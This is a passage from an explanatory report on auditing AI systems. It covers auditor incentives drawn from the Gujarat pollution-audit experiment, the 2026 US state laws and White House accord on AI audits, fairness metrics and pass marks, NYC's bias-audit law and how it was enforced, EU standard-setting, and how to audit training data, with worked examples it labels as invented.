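The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants with a high potential to pollute needed regular environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of an alternative, run jointly with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers followed 473 plants for two years and randomly assigned about half of them to the new system.

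Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The researchers found that the old system produced largely false reports. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

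Lack of skill does not explain the false reports, because the auditors already had the regulator's approval and the difference persisted when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. The regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

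The invented figures above help explain why such changes might work. Random assignment removes most of the £75,000 that a client is worth, because pleasing the client no longer brings repeat business. Back-checks make a false pass more likely to be exposed. If a second team repeats one audit in five and always notices a false pass, the expected cost of a false pass is at least £100,000, which is more than the client is worth. If the team notices only half of the false passes it rechecks, the expected cost falls to £50,000 and cheating is profitable again, unless random assignment has already removed the reward. The experiment introduced its main changes together, so its results cannot be used to work out how much each one contributed.

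### How far the result applies to AI

The old system in Gujarat resembled today's AI audits in that the audited company chose and paid the auditor, and outsiders could not easily check the findings. But pollution is easier to re-measure, because two technicians can test the same chimney against the same numerical limit. A second team could also run the same CVs through version 4.2 of the screening model and compare the pass rates, if the vendor has kept that version and the auditor has kept the test data. The team could not measure whether the vendor took age discrimination seriously enough in its risk assessment, so back-checks suit a system-level audit better than an audit of a management system.

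Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and its regulator could punish plants, which may be why more honest reports led to less pollution. A vendor that wants a voluntary certificate can refuse an auditor it did not choose, and if it accepts one, it may face no consequences for a bad report. The experiment's effect on honest reporting is therefore more likely to carry over to AI than its effect on the plants' behaviour.

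Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. If there are only three qualified firms, each will soon be assigned the same client again. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, expects a shortage of people who can audit the most advanced AI systems. It points out that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

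The 40 employers could still copy part of the Gujarat system by contract. Each could pay £1,500 a year into a fund that a trade association holds. The association would draw an auditor by lot from a shortlist, appoint it for a single two-year term, and occasionally pay another team to repeat some of the tests. Some employers would be tempted to let the others pay and then ask for the report. To prevent this, the vendor could add the contribution to every customer's price and pass it to the fund, without any say in choosing the auditor.

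### The state laws of 2026

Three American states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, but only Illinois requires AI companies to be audited. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July. California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but neither state requires an annual independent audit.

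The Illinois law, *SB0315*, concerns frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The audit duty applies only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year to judge whether they have substantially complied with the Act. Because the Act requires each developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, the auditor will partly be checking whether the company has followed its own framework.

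According to Latham & Watkins, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may require the auditor to read documents on site and may restrict note-taking.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also receives only a redacted copy, but the developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year.

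California's two laws apply to AI in general, so they could affect auditors of industrial and office systems. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) creates a public designation for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for these auditors, including technical expertise and freedom from the audited company's control. The auditors may charge the company they audit a market-rate fee. Nobody has to hire one, and the law states that it does not endorse any AI system.

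Under an earlier version of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, a developer sued over harm from a certified model would have started with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Legislators removed the presumption, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The presumption would have given companies a stronger incentive to get certified, but it would also have rewarded them for finding the most lenient certifier.

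According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit". SB 813 defines this term as an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit that a vendor commissions only to reassure customers may fall outside that definition.

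The law bars registered auditors from discussing a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from working there for 12 months afterwards. Without that waiting period, an auditor could finish a favourable report in June and join the company in July. However, the law also forbids audits by anyone whose interests could reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

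Virginia does not yet regulate AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition, which helped lawmakers with the Illinois and California bills, reports that HB 797 calls for a legislative commission to study how the state could license them. Legislators might consider a bill in early 2027.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

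The accord covers frontier models and describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. The committee is useful because it lets the auditor report to someone other than the managers whose work is under review.

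Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the outside assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, then agree on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks.

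Desai runs the certification firm Schellman, which would probably gain from the minimum qualifications the article proposes, but the complaint is fair. The accord's clause on outside audits, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" but leaves the companies to interpret those words. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so the audited companies may write the missing definitions themselves.

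| Arrangement | AI it covers | Does anyone have to have an audit? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models | Yes, developers with revenue above $500 million | Annual audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | AI in general | No | Criteria for expert auditors due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI in general | No, but auditors must register | Register due by January 2029 |
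| Virginia HB 797 | None yet | No | Possible licensing bill in 2027 |
| White House accord | Frontier models | No, six companies have promised to | Signed September 2026 |

The hypothetical vendor earns about £4 million a year from its 40 customers, so neither the Illinois audit duty nor the accord applies to it. If it sold to employers in California, its auditor might have to register, but these laws still wouldn't require the vendor to have an audit. New York City does require bias audits of some hiring tools.

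### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two signatories of the accord have since let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees' access. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

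In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. OpenAI has brought in more assessors than Anthropic, which may make it more likely that one will notice what another misses. However, an agreed scope can keep an assessor away from an awkward subject.

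An assessor who works inside a company for months can notice things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as a safety test that staff quietly stopped running. But these assessors are in a weaker position than bank examiners, who work for public authorities with legal powers over the bank. The assessors are there because the companies invited them, and they may also grow close to the people they work with every day.

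Both companies can remove material from a report about themselves. Some redaction is reasonable, because a full report might reveal a security weakness, but readers need to know where material was removed. SB 813 is a useful model. It requires an independent verification organisation that redacts its annual report to the state to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years. An employer could ask for the same in an audit of a CV-screening model, so that readers would at least know if a page on age discrimination had been removed.

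### Licensing AI auditors

A licence might strengthen an auditor's position by giving them something valuable to lose. It would also give buyers some assurance of competence. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training, and most agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management. The interviewees disagreed about how to apply these skills and who should certify people. Some warned that certified auditors might still work inconsistently, and Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet". The Gujarat results support this caution, since official approval did not keep those auditors honest.

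Licensing could also favour large audit firms, which can spread the cost of examinations, insurance and paperwork over many clients. California's AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. The state's accountancy board already supervises them, so the exemption may avoid duplication, but it gives accounting firms an advantage over specialist AI laboratories. Auditors are also harder to discipline when there are few of them. After Arthur Andersen's collapse left four dominant accounting firms, regulators had good reason to hesitate before putting another out of business.

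Small AI companies face a similar problem if customers or regulators come to expect expensive audits. A £60,000 audit would cost the invented vendor 1.5% of its revenue, but a rival with three customers paying £100,000 each would spend 20%. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *AB 1405*, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, raised concerns about the cost of audits in a letter about the bill and argued that the audit industry was still developing. Desai likewise warns against a process that small developers cannot afford.

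For now, a public register with back-checks looks better than a full licence. It would cost newcomers less, and it would show which auditors' findings are confirmed when someone repeats their tests. States could later use those results to decide what a licence should require. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different kinds of expertise, which would also help small firms. A university laboratory could then qualify to test the CV-screening model's error rates while an accredited certifier examined the vendor's procedures, and each would sign only its own part of the report.

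## Setting the pass mark: fairness, acceptable error and who decides

Suppose a laboratory has measured how often the CV-screening model selects applicants from different groups, and neither the vendor nor the employers dispute the figures. Someone still has to decide whether those selection rates are acceptable, because a standard can specify how to measure something without specifying how much of it to allow. When politicians lowered Scotland's drink-driving limit in 2014, from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, laboratories went on measuring blood alcohol as before.

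Auditors of AI have well-defined measures of fairness but few agreed limits, and some of the obvious limits are mathematically incompatible.

### Measuring a gap with the impact ratio

In the invented case, one employer receives 1,000 applications, 600 from people in group A and 400 from people in group B. The model selects 180 people from group A and 84 from group B by scoring them above the employer's cut-off. The selection rates are 30% and 21%. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group that does best:

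0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70

Two auditors who work from the same records and the same definition will get the same answer, but they may disagree about whether a ratio of 0.70 is acceptable. American employers have often used the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines and treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, note that the rule is not the legal test for discrimination and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

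A ratio of 0.70 is therefore a reason to investigate. The employer might find that the job requires a licence that fewer people in group B hold, or that the model lowers people's scores for career breaks that are irrelevant to the work. The ratio would be the same in both cases, but most people would judge them differently.

Chance also affects the result. If the auditor treats the 1,000 applicants as a sample of the people the model will score in future, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.56 to 0.88. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true value 95 times in 100.) The gap between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the true ratio could still be above 0.8. The model fails if the standard requires the whole interval to lie above 0.8, but passes if the standard fails only models whose whole interval lies below 0.8. The choice of rule determines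 whether the vendor or the applicants bear the risk of a wrong result.

Small groups make this problem much worse. Suppose 20 people from group C also apply and the model selects four. Their selection rate is 20% and their impact ratio is 0.67, which looks worse than group B's. But the 95% interval for their selection rate runs from about 8% to 42%. Dividing by group A's 30% gives a ratio between 0.27 and 1.39, so the model may be treating group C very badly or favouring it. If the model had selected one more person from group C, the ratio would have been 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule.

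If an auditor left small groups out, nobody would check how the model treats them. Combining employers' records would make the estimate more precise. If each of the 40 employers had 20 applicants from group C and the model selected 160 of the 800, the interval would narrow to between 17% and 23%. The combined figure could still hide a cut-off at one employer that excludes nearly everyone in the group.

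### Why fairness measures conflict

The impact ratio takes no account of whether applicants were qualified. Other measures do, provided that someone can establish who was qualified, for example by having experienced recruiters read every application. Four quantities describe how the model treats a group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group's applicants who are qualified.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.
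- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of qualified applicants whom the model rejects.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of unqualified applicants whom the model selects.

If PPV is the same in every group, selected applicants are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to. An equal FNR gives qualified people the same chance of selection in every group, and an equal FPR does the same for unqualified people. All three seem fair to ask for, but a model usually cannot meet them all, as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed with an identity published in 2017. She was studying tools that predict whether offenders will reoffend, but the arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no selection.

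Take a group of *n* applicants. The number of qualified people is *np*, and the model selects all of them except the share it wrongly rejects, so it selects *np* × (1 − FNR) qualified people. For each qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people. With a PPV of 0.8, for example, that is 0.2/0.8, or one unqualified person for every four qualified ones. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of unqualified people selected. Dividing that by the number of unqualified applicants, *n*(1 − *p*), gives the false-positive rate:

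FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two terms are the same for both, so a difference in base rates must produce a difference in false-positive rates. The table shows this for two invented groups of 1,000 applicants, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each.

| | Group D | Group E |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
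| Qualified applicants selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An unqualified person in group D is four times as likely to be selected as one in group E. The impact ratio is 0.40, far below the four-fifths threshold, even though qualified people in both groups have the same 80% chance of selection.

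The vendor could equalize the false-positive rates only by creating another difference between the groups. To raise group E's rate to 20%, the model would have to select 160 unqualified people from that group. Half of the group E applications that recruiters read would then come from unqualified people, compared with one in five from group D, and recruiters might start to distrust the scores of everyone in group E. To lower group D's rate to 5% while keeping its PPV at 0.8, the model could select only 25 unqualified and 100 qualified people, so it would reject 400 of the group's 500 qualified applicants.

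The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the model never selects an unqualified person, which makes the false-positive rate zero in every group. Otherwise, it shrinks as the base rates get closer. With base rates of 50% and 45%, the same PPV and FNR give false-positive rates of 20% and about 16%, which a standard that allowed a difference of five percentage points would accept. The measured base rates may also be wrong. If "qualified" means that a recruiter once hired someone similar, past discrimination can create a difference that does not exist among the applicants.

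Which measure matters most depends on the use. For a job applicant, the most harmful error is a false negative, whereas in a system that flags people for suspected fraud, a false positive puts an innocent person under investigation. A general standard on bias, such as the EU's draft, can define all these measures and require providers to report them, but requiring them all to be equal across groups would mean failing almost every imperfect model.

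### How much error is acceptable

Fairness between groups is only part of the decision, because a model can treat every group equally badly. Someone also has to decide how many good applicants the model may reject to save recruiters' time.

Some invented costs show what that involves. Suppose it costs the employer £250 to follow up an unqualified applicant, and finding a qualified one is worth £1,000. The employer gains on average by selecting anyone whose chance of being qualified, *q*, satisfies:

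*q* × £1,000 > (1 − *q*) × £250

The employer gains on average from selecting any applicant whose chance of being qualified is above 20%. But a qualified applicant who is turned away also loses something. If that loss is valued at another £1,000, the threshold falls to about 11%. Applicants between 11% and 20% are therefore worth selecting only if their own losses count. A statistician can calculate both thresholds but has no special authority to choose between them.

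### New York City's audit without a pass mark

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* standardises how bias is measured but sets no limit on it. It was the first law in the world to require organisations to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

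In New York City, an employer or employment agency may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and tell candidates they can ask for a different selection process or a reasonable accommodation. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), so one violation that lasted a year could cost almost $550,000.

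The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. These ratios compare selection rates if the tool selects people, or the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample if the tool gives scores. The published ratio can be misleading if the employer's real cut-off is much higher than the median. In the invented case, 310 of the 600 people in group A and 190 of the 400 in group B might score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.92, while the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off is still 0.70.

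The law requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 complies. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news coverage that nevertheless said the law made companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". An applicant who reads that a tool has "passed its bias audit" could easily make the same mistake. The published figures may still be useful, since a journalist, a lawyer or a rival vendor can draw conclusions from a ratio of 0.40. This only works if employers comply and people can find and trust the results.

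The measurement is also less standardised than it appears. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may leave out data from certain periods, as long as the report discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe building software for these audits at their own auditing firm. They list the reliability of the data and the impact ratio itself among the difficulties.

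The required tests do not cover age, disability or pregnancy, although discrimination on these grounds has long been a concern in hiring. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on the city's rule-making which found that industry lobbying helped produce both this narrow focus and the law's definition of the tools it covers. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override other conclusions, including a person's. Consumer Reports, in *New Research*, points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. An employer whose recruiters never open applications below the cut-off would find it hard to deny that its tool counts. One that shows recruiters the score beside each CV, and tells them to treat it as one factor among several, might conclude that it needs no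 audit.

### What employers published

Wright and colleagues searched for the audits and notices after the law took effect and found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law and how many had decided that it did not apply to them, a situation they called "null compliance". The reports were hard for job seekers to find because employers put them in different parts of their websites.

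The 13 reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. This is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because an employer that expected a poor result had a strong reason to decide that the law did not cover its tool. Information was also missing for 20% of the ratios, mainly those for Indigenous groups, for which small numbers are likely to be the biggest problem.

Gerchick and colleagues repeated the search over a longer period. Up to early November 2024, they found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although more than 98% used applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening, according to an industry report. The city kept no central collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers had erased earlier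 results by posting the new year's audit at the same web address.

Many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity, and the researchers found that tools could often be in breach of the four-fifths rule once the missing answers were taken into account. Suppose a model selects 150 of the 500 applicants who say they are in group A and 75 of the 300 who say they are in group B, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.83. It also selects 40 of the 200 who left the question blank. If all 200 belong to group B, that group's true selection rate is 115 out of 500, or 23%, and the ratio falls to 0.77, which is below four-fifths. An auditor who publishes only the 0.83 has calculated it correctly but has not told readers that the missing answers could put the tool in breach.

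### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. DCWP had found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

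Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They add that the 32 companies came from lists published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. DCWP had therefore checked companies that had already published something and could not have caught those that had published nothing.

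Otherwise, the department waited for complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. Even with a perfect helpline, complaints would be a poor way to find violations, because rejected applicants seldom know that a model scored their applications.

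DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints, annual monitoring and help from the technology office. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits and DLA Piper advises employers, so both gain if employers expect stricter enforcement. DCWP's refusals suggest that an employer that publishes nothing still runs a fairly low risk.

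A minimum ratio would not have fixed any of this, and might have given employers another reason to avoid publishing. But the law's record undermines a common hope that governments can rely on publicity instead of setting a limit. Publicity works only if the results are complete and available in one place, and New York's were neither.

### Who writes the European standards

New York's elected council could have set a limit but did not. In the EU, legislators left much of the detail of the AI Act to two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

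Corporate Europe Observatory argued that large technology companies dominated JTC 21, the committee responsible, and that the public could not check this. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants name their clients, and secure a better balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it on legislation.

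The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her letter to the Commission, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she said the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones, because they had to decide what level of safety and protection of fundamental rights was appropriate. She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement to the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor their work in detail, and in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law.

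The European Commission answered in February 2026 that it did accept responsibility for monitoring. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers on JTC 21. A dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Before citing a finished standard, the Commission would check that it matched the Act, left no room for arbitrary choices and contained reproducible tests. Once a standard was cited, the European Parliament or a member state could object, and the Commission could withdraw the citation.

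But the Commission refused the campaigners' main demands. It said that it did not know the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each one. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what without consent. The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which hold the copyright in the standards. That argument no longer applies to the text of EN 18286, the quality management standard, which the Commission cited in October 2026, but it still applies to the minutes of the meetings where people decided on that text.

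On dominance, the Commission relied on a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This counts against the simplest version of the complaint. But "independents" may include consultants with industry clients, which is why the campaigners wanted the clients' names. A headcount also doesn't show who has time to draft text and attend every meeting. Consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business organisations do take part, and the EU gives the four main ones a combined €4.2 million or so a year for all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process and a shortage of expertise still limit their participation.

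Some of these organisations have nonetheless had influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group that developed the quality management standard and is now developing the risk management standard, and a trade union representative chairs the group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

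In April 2026 the Ombudsman wrote that the Commission had clarified its monitoring role but that transparency remained an open issue. In her letter about a further meeting, she noted that the court had required access to finished standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make those bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

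### What experts should decide

There are good reasons to leave much of this work to expert committees. The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people with industry experience, and that companies are the main users of the result. It also objects that the rules for its own expert groups would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, including everyone who works for an AI provider. An engineer who has built screening tools will know how a vendor could inflate its results, for example by testing a model on CVs it was trained on, but most legislators will not. Consensus also makes it difficult for one company to write a rule that favours its own product, although competing companies may all prefer a lenient limit.

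These arguments are strongest for methods of measurement, such as how to calculate a false-negative rate or how many applicants a test needs. They are much weaker as a case for letting experts decide how many qualified people a model may reject. They also support letting industry take part, but the public can still be told who took part. A rule requiring experts to disclose their employers and clients, without excluding anyone, would answer the Commission's objection about conflicts of interest.

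The Commission's review cannot fully make up for the lack of a public decision. Officials can check whether a standard matches the Act, but the Act sets no maximum false-negative rate or minimum impact ratio. The Commission also says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. It could write common specifications if the finished standards prove inadequate, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. Since the draft standard on risk management lets the provider decide what risk is acceptable, the decision about the CV-screening model would pass from the legislators to the committee and then to the vendor.

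Instead of accepting the vendor's choice, an employer can write a limit into the contract before anyone runs the test, when neither side knows which limit would suit it. The contract might require the vendor to pay for an investigation if the impact ratio is below 0.8 at the employer's own cut-off, and allow the employer to cancel if the model rejects qualified people in one group much more often than in another. It should specify how large that difference may be, the smallest group for which the result counts, and how to treat applicants whose group is unknown. Applicants take no part in that negotiation, so an employer that wanted to take their interests seriously could show the proposed limits to a trade union or an equality organisation before signing, and publish them with the results.

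## Auditing the data and the training

Once the vendor and an employer have agreed on limits, the auditor has to check whether the model meets them. The training data and the vendor's records of the training are a good place to start, because mistakes there can make later test results misleading. For example, a model trained on the test CVs may do well on them and still misjudge new applicants.

### What to ask for and how to check it

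Suppose the vendor trained version 4.2 of the CV-screening model on 200,000 past applications. A contractor read each application together with the recruiter's notes and labelled it "suitable" or "unsuitable". The model learned to predict this label.

The vendor can probably supply a document about each step of this work, but to check a document, the auditor needs to compare it with something the vendor did not write for the audit.

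| Subject | What the vendor supplies | How the auditor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | List of employers and dates | Traces randomly chosen records back to the employer that supplied them |
| Legal basis for using it | Contracts and privacy notices | Reads the notice that applicants saw when they applied, and searches for records past their deletion date |
| Selection | Rules for keeping and dropping records | Reruns the rules on the raw data and compares the counts |
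| Labelling | Instructions to the contractor | Asks experienced recruiters to relabel a random sample without seeing the first labels |
| Gaps | Breakdown by job type and group | Compares the breakdown with the people who now apply to the 40 employers |
| Known errors | Error log | Looks in the log for errors found during the audit, and checks that corrections reached the training data |
| Code and data versions | Version numbers | Compares the approved files with those running on the vendor's servers |
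| Objective | Statement of what the model predicts | Reads the training code and compares it with the sales claims |
| Tuning steps | List of every version tried | Compares the list with computing bills, which may reveal missing runs |
| Separation of test data | Description of the split | Searches for the same applicants in both sets |
| Approvals | Signed release forms | Compares the signing dates with the server's record of when each version went live |
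| Changes | Change log | Compares two releases and asks about differences that the log omits |

Checking the objective often takes little time and can reveal a lot. If the vendor claims on its website that the model "predicts job performance" but the labels record recruiters' opinions, the model has learned to imitate recruiters. It may do that very well and still be poor at finding people who would do the job well.

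Emails and notes written while a dataset was being built are usually better evidence than a later summary. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that people build datasets through improvised decisions, which the documentation then presents as a tidy sequence of steps. The vendor's summary might state that it "excluded incomplete applications", while an old email might show that staff dropped 9,000 scanned paper forms because the software could not read them. Both accounts could be accurate, but the email would lead the auditor to ask whether older applicants had sent more of the paper forms.

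### Datasheets and model cards

Many of these questions come from two proposals by AI researchers. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset, like an electronic component, should have a datasheet that explains why it was created, what it contains and how it was collected. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short report on a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people.

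Standards and laws now call for much of the same information. The controls in ISO/IEC 42001 cover how a company acquires and prepares data, and whether it records the data's provenance, meaning where the data came from and what has happened to it since. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data behind a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Neither document sets a limit on wrong labels, and the European standards on data are still drafts.

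Many developers did not adopt these forms while they were voluntary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a large study that found only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had a model card. The cards are also hard for a purchasing manager to read. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025), a study of simpler labels for AI, describes them as still rather technical.

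A completed card may also contain claims that a reader cannot check. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment in model cards and evaluation reports, and judged 38.1% of them well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. The well-supported share was lowest for safety claims, at 26.3%. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* tried to verify 61 claims from 12 model creators using only the information published with them, and could directly verify 21%. The percentages depend on each author's judgement, because each devised or adapted a scoring scheme, but both papers found good support for only a minority of claims. An auditor with access to the vendor's files can check many claims that an outside reader cannot.

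### How many records to check

At four minutes each, relabelling all 200,000 applications would take more than 13,000 hours. A random sample gives a good estimate for far less work. Suppose a small trial suggests that about 10% of the labels are wrong, and the auditor wants to know the rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of records needed is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*² = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9/0.02² ≈ 864.4

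Here *p* is the expected error rate, *m* is the margin of two points (0.02), and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The auditor rounds up to 865 records, which take one recruiter about 58 hours.

The formula does not include the size of the dataset. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a randomly drawn record has a 10% chance of being mislabeled whether the dataset contains 200,000 records or 20 million, so a sample of 865 records is enough for either. A very small dataset needs somewhat fewer, about 740 for a dataset of 5,000, because the sample then covers a sizeable share of the dataset.

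Narrowing the margin of error from two percentage points to one would take a much larger sample of 3,458 records. The sample size also depends on the expected error rate. If nobody could estimate that rate, the cautious choice would be to assume 50% and check 2,401 records for a two-point margin.

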